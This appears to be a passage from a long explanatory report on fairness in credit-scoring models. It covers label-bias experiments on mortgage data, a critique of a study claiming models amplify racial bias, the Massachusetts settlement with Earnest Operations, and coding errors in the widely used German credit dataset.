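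This explains both the small denial gap and the poor AUC. The penalized model denied the fewest Hispanic applicants whom lenders had originally approved, but it also denied the fewest applicants whom lenders had originally denied. It denied more of the originally approved non-Hispanic applicants than any other model. When Ravichandran and colleagues tested the penalty on four standard data sets, raising the minority's rate of favorable predictions to at least 80% of the majority's reduced accuracy by 0% to 4.4%. But when one outcome is rare, a poor model can still have high accuracy at a single cutoff. In Tenev's data, approving everyone would match 93.5% of the original decisions.

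Averaging over groups, which Tenev adapted from work by the economists Pope and Sydnor, starts with a model that does include ethnicity. It scores each applicant as if they belonged to each group in turn and averages the results, using each group's share of all applicants as its weight:

$$E_{\text{avg}}(y \mid X) = \sum_g P(g)\, E(y \mid X, g)$$

A group-blind model learns almost the same formula, but with $P(g \mid X)$ in place of $P(g)$. Using $P(g)$ stops the county from serving as a clue to ethnicity. Hispanic applicants make up 7.2% of the sample, so the applicants in the earlier example get a score of 94.3% in both counties. The county can still affect the score if it predicts approval within each group.

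The third method, which is Tenev's own, takes the most favorable of the predictions:

$$E_{\max}(y \mid X) = \gamma \max_g E(y \mid X, g)$$

In the example, everyone gets 95%. Taking the maximum raises scores, so the factor $\gamma$ can scale them back down. $\gamma$ doesn't affect the table, because the cutoff there depends only on how the model ranks applicants.

Averaging and taking the maximum gave nearly identical results, because 97% of Hispanic applicants did better when scored as non-Hispanic. The two methods can differ more when the record is less biased. When Tenev trained on the original decisions, 18% of Hispanic applicants did better when scored as Hispanic. Averaging gives little weight to the patterns of a small group, so it could reject some of these applicants even though the best available estimate supports approval. Taking the maximum avoids this, at the risk of approving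 people for loans they will struggle to repay.

Neither method brought the Hispanic denial rate back to 9.5%. One reason is that the cutoff kept the overall denial rate at the altered record's 7.2% instead of the original 6.5%. When a lender corrects its scores but denies as many people as before, fewer denials for one group mean more for others. Here the denial rate for non-Hispanic applicants rose from 6.2% to 6.7%.

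A lender would have trouble noticing any of this in its own files, because it can test models only against the biased labels. On the altered records, the model that openly used ethnicity had the best AUC (0.798), followed by the group-blind model (0.776) and averaging (0.770). On the original decisions, the order reversed, with averaging at 0.785, the group-blind model at 0.784 and the model that used ethnicity at 0.780. These last three scores are too close to rank the models with confidence, but a lender that picked the model with the best score on its own records would pick the one that used ethnicity.

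### When the bias follows the neighborhood

For his second test, Tenev switched the same number of approvals to denials, but chose them by census tract. He started with the tracts that had the largest shares of Hispanic residents and switched approvals there whatever the applicant's ethnicity. The models' inputs included each applicant's county but not the tract. The group-blind model still denied many of the applicants whose approvals he had switched.

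Taking the most favorable prediction worked much less well this time. It repeated two-thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of the added denials of others. The method helps only applicants whose predictions would improve if they belonged to another group. In these tracts everyone had been refused, as in the variant of the two-district example where officers disliked a whole district, so changing an applicant's ethnicity had little effect on the prediction.

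Averaging did much better, but only because Tenev changed what it averaged over. He drew both an ethnicity and a county at random for each prediction:

$$E_{\text{avg}}(y_i \mid X_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} E(y_i \mid X_i, g_j, \text{county}_j)$$

Here $X_i$ leaves out ethnicity and county. Averaging over ethnicity alone would presumably have failed for the same reason that taking the maximum did. The maximum is hard to extend to counties, because almost every applicant would look acceptable under some combination of county and ethnicity.

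So the change in ranking mostly reflects what the modeler knew. Tenev knew that the bias operated through location, and he was willing to give up whatever legitimate information about risk the county provided. A lender would have to guess how the bias operated. The fairness penalty can be applied without that guess, and it again produced few denials of applicants whom lenders had approved, but it was again the worst at identifying those whom lenders had actually refused.

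### How far the results reach

The added bias raised Hispanic denials by almost 10 percentage points, far more than the 0.9 points of excess denials that Bhutta and colleagues found for Hispanic applicants in the confidential mortgage data. The experiment shows that ordinary underwriting inputs carry enough information about ethnicity for a model to reproduce a strong bias, but it doesn't show how much of a weak bias a model would reproduce.

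The pattern of the added bias was also artificial. Random denials affected strong and weak applicants alike, whereas Boston's lenders approved nearly all minority applicants with spotless files and seem to have treated the others more harshly. Bias concentrated on borderline applicants might be harder to separate from real risk. Tenev also judged repairs against the lenders' original decisions without claiming that those decisions were fair, so a method that recovered them perfectly would also recover any discrimination they already contained.

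He tested one cutoff and one value of $\mu$, and he gives no confidence intervals. The test sample had about 30,000 Hispanic applicants, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points on each of their denial rates. The difference between 13.5% and 13.6% is therefore within sampling error, but chance in the test sample can't plausibly explain the difference between 17.3% and 13.5%.

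No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by late 2026, though several research groups have run similar tests on other data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), researchers changed a fixed share of a disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. Changing even 20% of these labels had a sizable effect on the models' fairness, and label bias did considerably more harm than underrepresenting the group in the training data. This fits Tenev's finding that a very large sample does not protect against biased labels.

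Evidence on correcting bias is less encouraging. In a simulation of bank lending, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that most methods that adjust a model's predictions after training met none of the group fairness criteria. Tenev's averaging and maximum methods are both of this general type. Setting a separate cutoff for each group did work, but only because the simulated bias took a simple form. In the US, doing so would also be disparate treatment.

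*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) reports a result closer to Tenev's fairness penalty. Standard repairs generally made models fair, but the repaired models had limited accuracy in predicting unbiased labels. The paper proposes building an assumed probability of bias into the model. This works if the modeler can estimate that probability, for example from a small set of cases with trustworthy labels. A lender could try to create such a set by having new underwriters review a sample of old applications without seeing names or addresses.

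### A claim that models amplify bias

Other researchers have trained models on unaltered mortgage decisions. In *AI and Housing Discrimination*, published in the journal AI and Ethics, Zou and Khern-am-nuai (2022) used 2.9 million applications from the public HMDA file for 2019. They concluded that an ordinary model amplified racial bias in the records, and that adjusting the model for fairness left black applicants, white applicants and lenders worse off.

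Their evidence for amplification is that the approval rate for black applicants, divided by the rate for everyone else, was lower in a model's predictions than in the data. In the data, the rates were 18.1% and 39.6%, a ratio of 0.46. In the logistic regression model's predictions, they were 11.1% and 33.7%, a ratio of 0.33.

Whether this counts as amplification depends on the measure. The study's later test on 572,326 applications compares lenders' decisions with a model's predictions as follows:

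| | Lenders' decisions | Ordinary model | Fairness-adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 17.9% | 10.7% | 28.4% |
| Other applicants approved | 39.7% | 28.1% | 29.8% |
| Agreement with lenders, black applicants | | 92.6% | 77.9% |
| Agreement with lenders, other applicants | | 86.8% | 84.9% |

The ratio of approval rates again falls with the ordinary model, from 0.45 to 0.38, but the gap shrinks from 21.7 to 17.4 percentage points. Black applicants' denial rate also falls relative to other applicants', from 1.36 times as high to 1.24 times. The model approved fewer people in both groups, and when approvals become rare, the ratio can drop sharply without the gap growing. A cutoff can also widen a gap when the underlying decisions are fair, so even a clear increase in the gap would not show that the model had amplified discrimination.

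### Whether the public file can show bias

Zou and Khern-am-nuai describe the racial difference in approvals as causal. They matched black applicants with others who had similar recorded characteristics, reweighted the data, and used a causal forest, which estimates effects by comparing similar cases across many decision trees. With every method, they found that black applicants were less likely to be approved. They estimated the difference at about 4 percentage points using the causal forest.

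These methods can isolate the effect of race only if the data contain everything else that differs between the groups and affects decisions. The public file omits credit scores, which account for much of the black-white denial gap in the confidential data. The study's numerical inputs also omit income but include the minority share of the census tract's population, which gives a model a direct clue to race.

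As a check, the researchers replaced race with six other variables, such as the tract's population, and found no significant effects. This makes it less likely that their methods would produce an effect for any variable. The check doesn't address the missing credit scores, which could create a false effect of race without creating one for tract population.

The study's sample is also odd, with only 1.1 million approvals and a denial rate of 62%. Lenders received 15.1 million applications in 2019 and made 9.3 million loans, according to the CFPB's *FFIEC Announces Availability of 2019 Data on Mortgage Lending*. The sample's denial rates are 82% for black applicants and 64% for white ones, while American Banker's *CFPB missed opportunity to call out lending discrimination, critics say* gives rates of 16% and 6.1% for conventional home-purchase loans that year. The sample is not limited to purchase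 loans, but that can hardly explain such a difference. Zou and Khern-am-nuai mention only "standard pre-processing", which evidently removed most of the approved applications. If it removed a larger share of approvals for one group than for another, it also changed the gap the study was meant to measure.

One of the study's tables makes this hard to notice. It gives white applicants' "percentage of approval" as 57%, which is approvals divided by denials. The actual approval rate in the sample was 36%.

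The CFPB says in its announcement that HMDA data alone cannot establish whether a lender is complying with fair lending laws. The study's data support the claims that black applicants fared worse and that a model trained on the records would continue the pattern. Some of that pattern may well be bias, but the public file can't show how much.

### Did fairness leave everyone worse off?

The fairness-adjusted model came from a method that reweights and relabels the training data until both groups have similar approval rates. The model approved 12,494 black applicants, up from 4,722, and 157,679 other applicants, up from 148,611. It is not obvious how these additional approvals made applicants worse off.

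The argument about black applicants concerns their average approved loan, which fell by 36%, from $258,250 to $163,820. But the model only approved or denied applications. The average fell because the adjusted model approved more people who had asked for smaller loans. Total lending to black applicants, calculated as the average loan times the number of approvals, rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.0 billion.

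The cost to lenders is equally uncertain. Zou and Khern-am-nuai count 16,488 additional "false positives", an increase of 362%, and treat them as costly mistakes. In this study, a false positive is an applicant whom the model approved but the lender had denied. HMDA data don't include repayment, so nobody knows how many of these people would have defaulted. If lenders had denied some of them unfairly, approving them corrects an error. Lenders still have reason to worry, because the adjusted model approved a net 16,840 more people, and all but 352 of that increase came from applicants whom lenders had denied. Sarwal and Islam (2024) report in *Algorithmic Lending Bias* that reweighting HMDA data can significantly reduce disparities, but a smaller disparity doesn't show whether the newly approved applicants are the ones whom lenders wrongly refused.

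Khern-am-nuai has since drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same numbers. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that disagreement with a biased outcome is a poor measure of what is lost by making a model fairer, and that mortgage lenders should not worry about losing accuracy. They apply this argument to a model that looks for applicants similar to people who repaid their loans. But the model in the mortgage study learned from approvals, not repayment.

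Tenev's experiment supports part of their argument. Averaging over groups was slightly less accurate than the group-blind model when measured against the biased record, but at least as accurate when measured against the original decisions. The fairness penalty, however, made predictions of the original decisions clearly worse, and biased labels cannot explain that loss. The adjustment in the mortgage study resembles the penalty more than the averaging, because it brings approval rates closer together regardless of what caused the difference. A lender using it would have reason to check how well the newly approved borrowers repaid.

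## Earnest Operations: a model allegedly built to repeat earlier loan decisions

Tenev's experiment showed that a model can learn unfair denials that he had added to a lending record. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general accused the lender Earnest Operations of designing a model to replicate its own earlier decisions. Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones, replacing a borrower's old loans with a new one.

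The details are allegations the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office made under ECOA and the state's consumer protection law. They appear in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that settled the matter without a lawsuit. Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any law, and no court has ruled on them.

### Three stages and an underwriter

Earnest offered personal loans from 2014 to 2020, refinancing from 2015 and new student loans from 2019. Its automated process generally had three stages, called "prescreen decline," "quick decline" and "risk score." The first two included knockout rules, which are fixed requirements for eligibility. The models produced a score used to recommend whether to approve the applicant and at what interest rate.

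Formally, only a senior credit officer or a credit committee could approve an exception to the model's recommendation, but in practice underwriters could override it on both approvals and prices until 2018. Earnest had no written policy on how to make exceptions and did not routinely record how underwriters decided them. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but did not explain how to weigh them.

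Underwriters relied partly on the theory that some careers, degrees and jobs predict a high future income. Someone with a job at a top law firm could get a better rate than their score alone would have given them. A single adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. In internal messages, staff worried that underwriters were misapplying the adjustments and discussed individual underwriters' biases. The settlement does not describe those biases or allege that the overrides favored any racial group.

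The allegations about how Earnest chose its borrowers involve different routes to unequal treatment:

| Practice | Period | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriters overrode the model | Until 2018 | Human discretion |
| The refinancing model used the default rate of the applicant's school | Until September 13, 2017 | Proxy |
| Earnest refused applicants without at least a green card | Until June 30, 2023 | Explicit rule |
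| The model for new student loans replicated refinancing decisions | Product launched in 2019 | Copied decisions |

### Which model copied what

The settlement is more specific about Earnest's models than the attorney general's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The press release describes Earnest as training its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions," which could suggest that all of them learned from underwriters' approvals and denials.

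The refinancing model began as a scorecard. People chose the variables and weights they thought would predict default. The attorney general alleges that Earnest had no firm procedures for determining whether those variables did. If so, the scorecard may have been badly designed, but hand-picked weights do not copy past approvals. The settlement still counts the scorecard as an "artificial intelligence model" because it defines the term to include any algorithmic tool Earnest used for automated underwriting.

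Earnest allegedly designed its later model, for new student loans, "in part or in whole" to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model would have learned from decisions that reflected both the scorecard and the underwriters' overrides.

The settlement does not explain why Earnest would do this. One plausible reason is that a lender launching a new product has no repayment history for it, and students usually don't start repaying in full until they leave school. Earnest did have several years of refinancing decisions, but those applicants had typically finished their degrees, and Earnest's chief executive said in the Lend Academy Podcast's *Podcast 186* (2019) that income was the most important indicator in its underwriting. Many students have little income and need a co-signer, so even a fair set of refinancing decisions might poorly predict which students would repay.

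A model trained on arbitrary decisions can be fairer than the people who made them. Suppose underwriters approved 60% of borderline applicants more or less at random. A model would learn a 60% chance of approval for all of them and treat them alike. The danger comes from patterns in the decisions, which a model can copy. If underwriters regularly favored people at prestigious law firms, a model given applicants' employers could learn to do the same, and a protected group with few members in such jobs would lose out. The settlement doesn't show how much of the underwriters' discretion followed a pattern.

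A model trained to repeat earlier decisions can also preserve a rule that the lender has dropped. Suppose a scorecard approves applicants with at least 60 points, after deducting 5 points for a degree from a school with a high default rate. Among 100 applicants with 62 points before the deduction, 30 have such a degree, so the lender refuses those 30 and approves the other 70. The lender then abolishes the deduction but keeps the old decisions on file. A new model trained on those decisions can learn the penalty if it has an input that separates the two groups of schools, such as school rank. Without any information about schools, it would learn a 70% approval rate for all 100.

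This could have happened at Earnest, because the company removed the school default rate from its refinancing model in 2017 and ended underwriters' discretion in 2018, before it launched new student loans in 2019. The settlement also mentions school rank and degree type among the inputs to the two products' models, but it does not specify which model used which input or which years of refinancing decisions the later model was supposed to replicate.

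### The default rate of an applicant's school

The US Department of Education publishes a cohort default rate for each college, which is the percentage of the college's borrowers who default on certain federal loans within three years of starting repayment. Earnest's scorecard turned this rate into a subscore that contributed to the applicant's total score. The attorney general alleges that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to be penalized, in both approvals and loan terms.

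School default rates can act as a proxy for race because students of different races attend different schools. In 2008–09, according to the CFPB's *Private Student Loans* (2012), about 41% of Black students and 37% of Hispanic students attended schools with default rates of 10% or more, compared with 26% of white students. The CFPB cautioned that the correlation did not imply a causal link between minority enrollment and default, and that it had no data on individual loan applications.

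A federal case against another lender shows the effect on graduates more clearly. According to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. SouthEast Bank* (2025), the bank refused to refinance loans for graduates of any school whose default rate exceeded the national average. The cutoff was 10.8% between September 2018 and February 2020. Among people earning bachelor's degrees from schools that met the bank's other requirements, that cutoff excluded 17.8% of Black graduates, 6.7% of Hispanic graduates and 4.4% of white graduates. A Morehouse College graduate with a credit score of 790 could not find his school on the application's drop-down list.

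Hispanic graduates were about 1.05 to 1.6 times as likely as white graduates to be excluded, depending on the period. In the complaint, their risk of exclusion is 0.84 to 1.17 times that of all other graduates, but that group includes Black graduates, whom the policy excluded most often. The comparison with white graduates is consistent with the direction of the allegation against Earnest, which is also about Hispanic applicants compared with white ones.

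None of these figures measures what happened at Earnest. SouthEast applied its cutoff regardless of credit score, while an applicant to Earnest could make up for a poor school subscore with other strengths. At Earnest, the subscore would have affected approval most for applicants near the threshold, though it could also have raised the interest rate for others. The SouthEast figures also cover graduates in general, not just applicants.

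A school's default rate might help predict risk, for example if it reflects how much employers value the school's degrees, but it is a crude measure for refinancing. The Justice Department notes that high rates typically result from students who leave without a degree, and that the calculation omits some loans for advanced degrees. A refinancing lender mostly deals with graduates and can look at their own incomes and credit histories. The Massachusetts settlement doesn't report how well the school rate predicted default once Earnest knew a borrower's income and credit history, so it is unclear whether creditworthiness justified using the rate.

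Lenders had reason to know about the problem before Earnest dropped the variable. In 2014 the FDIC found that Sallie Mae Bank and Navient Solutions had violated ECOA by using school default rates to price private student loans, according to *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, from Senator Warren's office. Navient bought Earnest in 2017. In *Disparate Impact Lives*, the lawyers Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) say the Massachusetts case applies a familiar theory about school default rates with a new focus on AI. They add that states can still bring such cases as the federal government retreats from disparate impact.

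### A rule that needed no proxy

Earnest applied its green-card rule at the prescreen stage. It refused any applicant who lacked at least a green card, which gives a non-citizen permanent residence, without assessing whether the person could repay. It turned down Massachusetts applicants for all three of its products this way.

Earnest openly listed citizenship or eligible permanent residence as a requirement for refinancing in a March 2020 letter to senators, reproduced in the Senate Banking Committee's *Appendix* (2020), so no statistical test was needed to find this rule. Whether the rule was legal was a harder question, because ECOA protects national origin but does not list immigration status. The attorney general alleged that refusing people for their immigration status created a risk of unequal outcomes by national origin.

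The rule also left Earnest without repayment data for the people it screened out. A model trained on past decisions that included these refusals could learn the rule even after Earnest deleted it. The settlement requires Earnest to ensure that no underwriting model replicates the automatic refusal.

### Reasons that were missing from the menu

ECOA requires a lender to give specific reasons when it denies an application. Earnest's employees had to choose these reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions lacked educational factors that the models used. If the real reason was missing, the employee picked another one. When Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, the model sometimes produced none. An employee then had to explain the denial without being able to see why the model had made it.

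An applicant who receives the wrong reason may spend months fixing a problem that did not cause the denial. Wrong reasons also make the lending record less useful as evidence. An auditor who searched it for denials based on an applicant's school would have missed those that an employee had attributed to something else.

### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to the state. The attorney general may use the money to compensate consumers but doesn't have to, and the agreement does not require Earnest to reopen old applications. In the SouthEast case, by contrast, the Justice Department announced a $1.5 million settlement that included compensation for refused applicants. That case also ended without findings, as the law firm Orrick notes in *DOJ and bank settle allegations of discrimination in student loan refinancing* (2025).

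Earnest must test its underwriting models and knockout rules for fair-lending problems every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must appoint a team to oversee its algorithms, and it must use interpretable models so that it can give applicants accurate reasons for its decisions. Its models may not use a school's rank or cohort default rate as an input, but they could still use some other facts about an applicant's education, such as degree type.

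Earnest must keep unusually detailed records of each application: the inputs, the model's prediction, how the prediction affected the decision, the outcome and the price. If it makes the loan, it must add the borrower's repayment history. It must also document any decision that involves human judgment and keep that documentation for at least four years. A researcher could use these records to separate the model's recommendation from an underwriter's override. The alleged lack of records before 2018 would have made this difficult.

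The required data do not include race or ethnicity, so testing would probably rely on estimates based on names and addresses. The CFPB warned in 2012 that addresses can be misleading when students apply from a dormitory or a temporary apartment.

### The gap that nobody published

The settlement gives no approval rates by race and no estimate of how many people the school default rate affected. It also includes no test of whether the later model reproduced the refinancing decisions, or any racial gap in them. The attorney general alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, so the company may not have had this information either.

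Earnest's 2020 letter contains the closest public figures. Between April 2019 and January 2020, Earnest approved 64.2% of applicants for its main refinancing loan from schools with significant minority enrollment and 73.5% of those from other schools. It attributed the difference to applicants' incomes and credit profiles. Earnest wrote that by then degree type was the only educational information it used for this loan, so the school default rate can't have contributed directly to the gap.

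These figures group applicants by school, not by race, and include no controls. They also cover few people from schools with significant minority enrollment. Earnest approved 73.4% of all applicants, almost the same as its rate for other schools, which implies that schools with significant minority enrollment accounted for at most about 2% of applications. The letter gives no approval rates for the new student loans, whose model allegedly copied earlier decisions, because Earnest had only piloted them and did not yet have enough data.

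The letter and the settlement also conflict on testing. Earnest told the senators that its compliance team used transactional testing to look for discrimination in decisions that involved human judgment. The attorney general alleges that it did no such testing. The allegation has no date, so Earnest may have begun testing after underwriters had lost most of their discretion.

An investigator checking the copying allegation would need the refinancing decisions used to build the later model, the model's inputs, and its recommendations for new applicants. The settlement requires Earnest to keep an inventory of its models and the data used to train each one, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance for several years. The attorney general has agreed to keep Earnest's confidential information private, so the public may never learn what the later model copied.

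## Public credit data sets from Germany and Taiwan

Most lenders can keep their lending records private, so researchers who want to test a method for making credit models fairer often use a few public files. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 558 articles on fair algorithms from 2014 to June 2021 and found that 35 used a file of German bank loans and 11 used one of Taiwanese credit card accounts. Only two data sets were used more often than the German one, and neither was about lending.

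### A bank's loans from the 1970s

The German credit data describe 1,000 loans that a regional bank in southern Germany, probably Hypo Bank, made between 1973 and 1975. Walter Häußler used them in the late 1970s for a doctoral thesis, and the UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online collection of data sets, published them in 1994. Each row has 20 facts about the borrower and the loan, such as savings, job, age and the loan's purpose. It also has a repayment label, which is "good" if the borrower paid every installment on time and "bad" for anything from a late payment to a default.

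The bank had approved everyone in the file, so researchers cannot use it to measure a denial gap or to check whether the bank held women to a stricter standard. The file also has the usual problem of selective labels. Readers can easily miss that it contains only approved loans, because papers often describe its rows as applications. *Fairness definitions explained* (2018), which uses the file to illustrate the main definitions of a fair model, describes it as information about 1,000 loan applicants.

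The file contains 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. That is a far higher share of bad loans than a random sample of the bank's loans would have, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data. This oversampling exaggerates differences between groups. Suppose that only 5% of the bank's loans were bad, and that loans were sampled without regard to group. If 35% of one group's loans in the file are bad and 28% of another's, the real rates would be about 6.2% and 4.6%. A gap of 7 percentage points in the file would correspond to 1.6 points at the bank.

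### Searching for discriminatory rules

The file owes some of its popularity to early research on discrimination by algorithms. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, proposed searching records for rules that link a set of characteristics to an outcome, and then checking how much a protected trait changes the result. They tried this on the German data. The extended version of their work, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, measures the change by what they call extended lift:

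$$\text{extended lift} = \frac{P(C \mid A, B)}{P(C \mid B)}$$

Here $C$ is the outcome, $B$ is a context such as the purpose of the loan, and $A$ is the protected trait. In the German data, 17.8% of borrowers without known savings had bad loans. Among those the code table listed as divorced, separated or married women, the figure was 27%, so the extended lift was 1.52. An analyst chooses a threshold and flags every rule that reaches it.

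The method can also find discrimination in a file that omits race. In one hypothetical example, 25% of New Yorkers have a bad credit rating, but 95% do in one neighborhood, where 80% of people are Black. Even if all of the remaining 5% are Black, they make up only 5/80, or 6.25%, of the neighborhood's Black residents. At least 93.75% of Black residents there must have bad ratings, more than 3.7 times the citywide rate. Anyone with census data can do this calculation, so deleting the race column does not make a rule that links the neighborhood to bad credit harmless.

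The German results, however, are weak evidence of discrimination. According to one rule, older non-single women who borrowed to buy a used car had bad loans six times as often as used-car buyers in general. That rule was based on 0.3% of the file, or three people. Because the search allowed rules based on so few people, it produced 20 million rules involving a protected trait, and some were bound to look extreme by chance.

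The "bad" class records how these borrowers repaid, but Ruggieri and colleagues also write as if someone had assigned it in a past decision. As in the Boston debate, repayment is poor evidence of how a lender treated a borrower. The method is better suited to files whose labels record decisions.

### Swapping labels

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders wanted to repair training data as well as search it. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), they proposed changing as few labels as possible until the gap between groups disappears, and they tested this on credit data. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, work through the method with ten job applicants. Employers accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, a gap of 40 percentage points. The number of labels to change in each group is the gap multiplied by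 a term that depends on the groups' sizes:

$$M = 0.4 \times \frac{5 \times 5}{10} = 1$$

To choose which labels to change, they train a model on the original data and score each applicant's chance of acceptance. They then accept the rejected woman with the highest score and reject the accepted man with the lowest. These are the candidates:

| Applicant | Score | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|
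| Woman, high school, education job | 40% | Rejected | Accepted |
| Two women, university, education jobs | 2% | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man, high school, healthcare job | 69% | Accepted | Rejected |
| Man, university, board job | 89% | Accepted | Accepted |
| Two men, high school, board jobs | 98% | Accepted | Accepted |

Three of the five applicants in each group now have a favorable label, and the final model learns from the altered data. Kamiran and Calders also describe a method that keeps the labels but gives rows different weights. If sex and acceptance were unrelated, accepted women would make up 50% × 60% = 30% of the rows. They make up 20%, so each one gets a weight of 1.5.

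Swapping labels makes sense if the woman was rejected because of bias, but the method picks her because she was a borderline case, without establishing that bias was the reason. The swap is harder to defend when the labels record repayment, because it changes a borrower who paid late into one who paid on time, and the reverse. On the German data, the method closes the gap by training the model on false repayment records.

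Kamiran and Calders also show that removing the protected trait may not be enough. A decision tree trained on the German file rated one group as good risks more often than the other, by 11.09 percentage points. When the tree was trained without the protected trait, the gap was still 9.32 points. The trait was probably age, because the 2009 paper divided the German borrowers at age 25, according to the documentation for AIF360, a software toolkit for measuring and reducing bias. Many later researchers chose sex instead, which turned out to be a mistake.

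### A code shared by women and single men

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping reported that the published code table for the German data was wrong. The entries for foreign workers were reversed, for example, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. Such errors make no difference to a model, which sees only the codes, but they mislead anyone trying to interpret its predictions. The most serious error for fairness research was in the variable that combines sex and marital status:

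| Code | Borrowers | Original code table | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Non-single women and single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Following the original table gives 310 women and 690 men, the counts used in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022). But the 310 include all the single men, and the 92 single women, the only borrowers who can be clearly identified as women, are counted as men. The true number of women could be from 92 to 402.

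*Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) reports that women in the file were 27% more likely than men to have a bad credit rating. The file has 300 bad loans, so this works out to 109 of the 310 supposed women (35.2%) and 191 of the 690 supposed men (27.7%), a gap of 7.5 points.

The real gap depends on who in code 2 had the bad loans. Suppose that half of the people with this code are women, and that 25 of the 92 single women had bad loans, about the same rate as for the supposed men overall. Here are three possibilities:

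| Bad loans within code 2 | All women | All men | Women's rate minus men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 women, 39 men | 95 of 247 (38.5%) | 205 of 753 (27.2%) | +11.2 points |
| 55 women, 54 men | 80 of 247 (32.4%) | 220 of 753 (29.2%) | +3.2 points |
| 39 women, 70 men | 64 of 247 (25.9%) | 236 of 753 (31.3%) | −5.4 points |

The file would look the same in all three cases, so it can't show which sex repaid better or by how much. If single men were the worst payers, perhaps because they were younger, researchers have been blaming women for single men's late payments. The rules Ruggieri and colleagues found about non-single women have the same problem because they also rely on code 2.

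Even with correct codes, the file would be too small to measure gender gaps well. The standard error of the 7.5-point gap is about 3.2 points. Researchers usually hold back part of the data for testing, and with 300 test cases the standard error rises to almost 6 points, so a difference of a few points between two fairness methods could easily be due to chance.

Experiments that used the wrong groups still have some value. If a method equalizes predictions between people with code 2 and everyone else, it can presumably do the same for two other groups of similar size. But such an experiment does not show that the model treats women fairly. Fabris and colleagues call experiments that extract sex from this file "noisy at best" and recommend skepticism about broad claims based on it.

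### Use after the correction

The corrected file has been available since November 2019, but many researchers have kept using the old one. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) splits the combined variable into separate columns for sex and marital status, although the correction had shown that this can't be done. The documentation for the AIF360 toolkit still gives sex as an example of a protected trait in the German data. A researcher who loads the file through the toolkit may never see the original codes.

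Researchers were still using both the German and Taiwanese data sets in 2026, although nobody seems to have published a count of how often they used either one in 2025 and 2026. *First-See-Then-Design* (April 2026) calls the German data a "widely used benchmark" and again uses the combined variable to divide the borrowers into men and women. It says the label shows whether an applicant "is considered creditworthy", although the bank had considered all of them creditworthy enough for a loan. A January 2026 paper about gender used the Taiwanese data.

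### Gender in Taiwanese credit card records

The Taiwanese file covers 30,000 credit card accounts and has a separate column for gender, so it avoids the coding problem in the German file. It also records each cardholder's age, education, marital status, credit limit, recent bills and payments, and whether the person defaulted. Like the German file, it leaves out people who were refused credit.

The twelve models in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, the January paper, came from combining two types of model, three ways of compensating for the small number of defaults, and two sets of inputs. One set included personal details such as age and marital status, and the other was purely financial. The researchers checked the models with three standard measures:

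| Measure | What it compares between women and men | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Ratio of the rates of favorable predictions | 1 |
| Demographic parity difference | Difference between those rates | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | Differences in predictions among people with the same actual outcome | 0 |

All twelve models came close to the ideal values, and the best disparate impact ratio was 0.99. These results are less impressive than they sound because the first two measures use the same two rates, and a model that made the same prediction for everyone would pass all three. The models were right 76% to 78% of the time. Predicting that nobody would default would have been right about 75% of the time, because about a quarter of the cardholders defaulted.

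The researchers then trained other models to predict gender from the remaining columns. The best had an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The models did better when the inputs included age and marital status, though a US lender could not use marital status in a credit model. Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and the most recent bill predicted gender best.

A clue this weak would pass on only a small part of a bias. Suppose half of a bank's customers are women, and 65% of women but only 35% of men have low credit limits. Guessing gender from the limit gives an AUC of 0.65. Suppose loan officers refuse women 10 percentage points more often than men with the same limit. A group-blind model that learns from their decisions adds 6.5 points to the predicted refusal rate for people with low limits and 3.5 points for those with high limits. On average, this adds 5.45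 points for women and 4.55 for men, so only 0.9 points of the 10-point gap remain. In the two-district town, where district matched group membership 90% of the time, the remaining gap would be 6.4 points. An approval cutoff could still turn a small difference in predictions into a larger difference in approvals.

The Taiwanese models learned from defaults rather than loan officers' decisions, so they could not directly copy bias in approvals. The research on women applicants showed that a clue to gender can even help women in a model that predicts repayment, if they repay better than similar men.

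The credit limit is a more plausible route for discrimination than the other financial inputs, because a bank sets it. If banks gave women lower limits than men with the same finances, a model that treats a low limit as a sign of risk would penalize women a second time. But limits could also differ because incomes did, and the data set has no income column to check this. The paper does not report whether women had higher or lower limits than men. Its evidence is a correlation, which is not enough to support its conclusion that credit limits and repayment history carry "deeply embedded gender stereotypes." The researchers leave causal analysis to future work.

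The researchers could have checked calibration, since the file records both gender and default. If a model gave each borrower in a group a 20% chance of default, and 15% of the women and 25% of the men in that group defaulted, the model would be overstating the women's risk, even if it had a perfect score on demographic parity.

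## Unequal credit histories: what more flexible models learn from them

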